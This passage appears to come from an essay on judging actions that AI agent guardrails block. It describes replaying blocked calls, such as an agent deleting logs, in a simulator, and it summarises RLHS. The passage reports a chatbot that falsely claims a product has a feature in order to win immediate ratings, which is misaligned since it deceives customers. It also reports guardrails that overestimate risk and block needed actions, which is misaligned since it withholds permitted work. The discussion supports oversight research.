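The simulator also drew on the original transcripts to produce realistic results. If a guardrail had stopped the real run early, it would have cut off the real outcome and left the simulator with less material about the project and the people involved, so the replay would probably have been less convincing.

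A company can reduce this loss by saving the complete state of the system whenever its guardrail blocks a call. For the log deletion, investigators could run the command on a copy of the server from Monday and see which files it removes and what the agent does next. They still wouldn't know whether an auditor was going to ask for those files.

### Judging after a simulated outcome

When an action's real outcome is missing, a person can judge the action after seeing a simulated outcome. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for training chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot on ratings that people give its answers straight away. Those ratings depend on what people expect to happen next, which the chatbot can influence. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a product has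 a feature the customer needs, because the customer finds out only after buying it.

In RLHS, a language model simulates what happens after the conversation, such as the customer buying the product and trying to use the feature, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied at first but left them with worse results than training on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Their theoretical analysis indicates that hindsight can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world.

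Developers could label blocked actions in the same way. A simulator would continue the episode from the blocked call, and an evaluator would decide whether the result counts as harm. The simulator would need to run the week after the log deletion many times, because most runs would contain no audit. If the true risk is 6 per cent, about 6 in every 100 runs should end with someone needing a missing record.

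Those frequencies are only as accurate as the simulator. Liang and colleagues tested whether the method improves advice, not whether it gives accurate probabilities of rare or distant harm. If the same model is both simulator and harm predictor, it can also confirm its own false alarms. For example, a model that blocked the deletion because it overestimates the chance of an audit will also simulate too many audits. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Developers can compare the simulator's frequencies with what happened after calls that the guardrail allowed, but the simulator may not be as accurate for the calls that were blocked.
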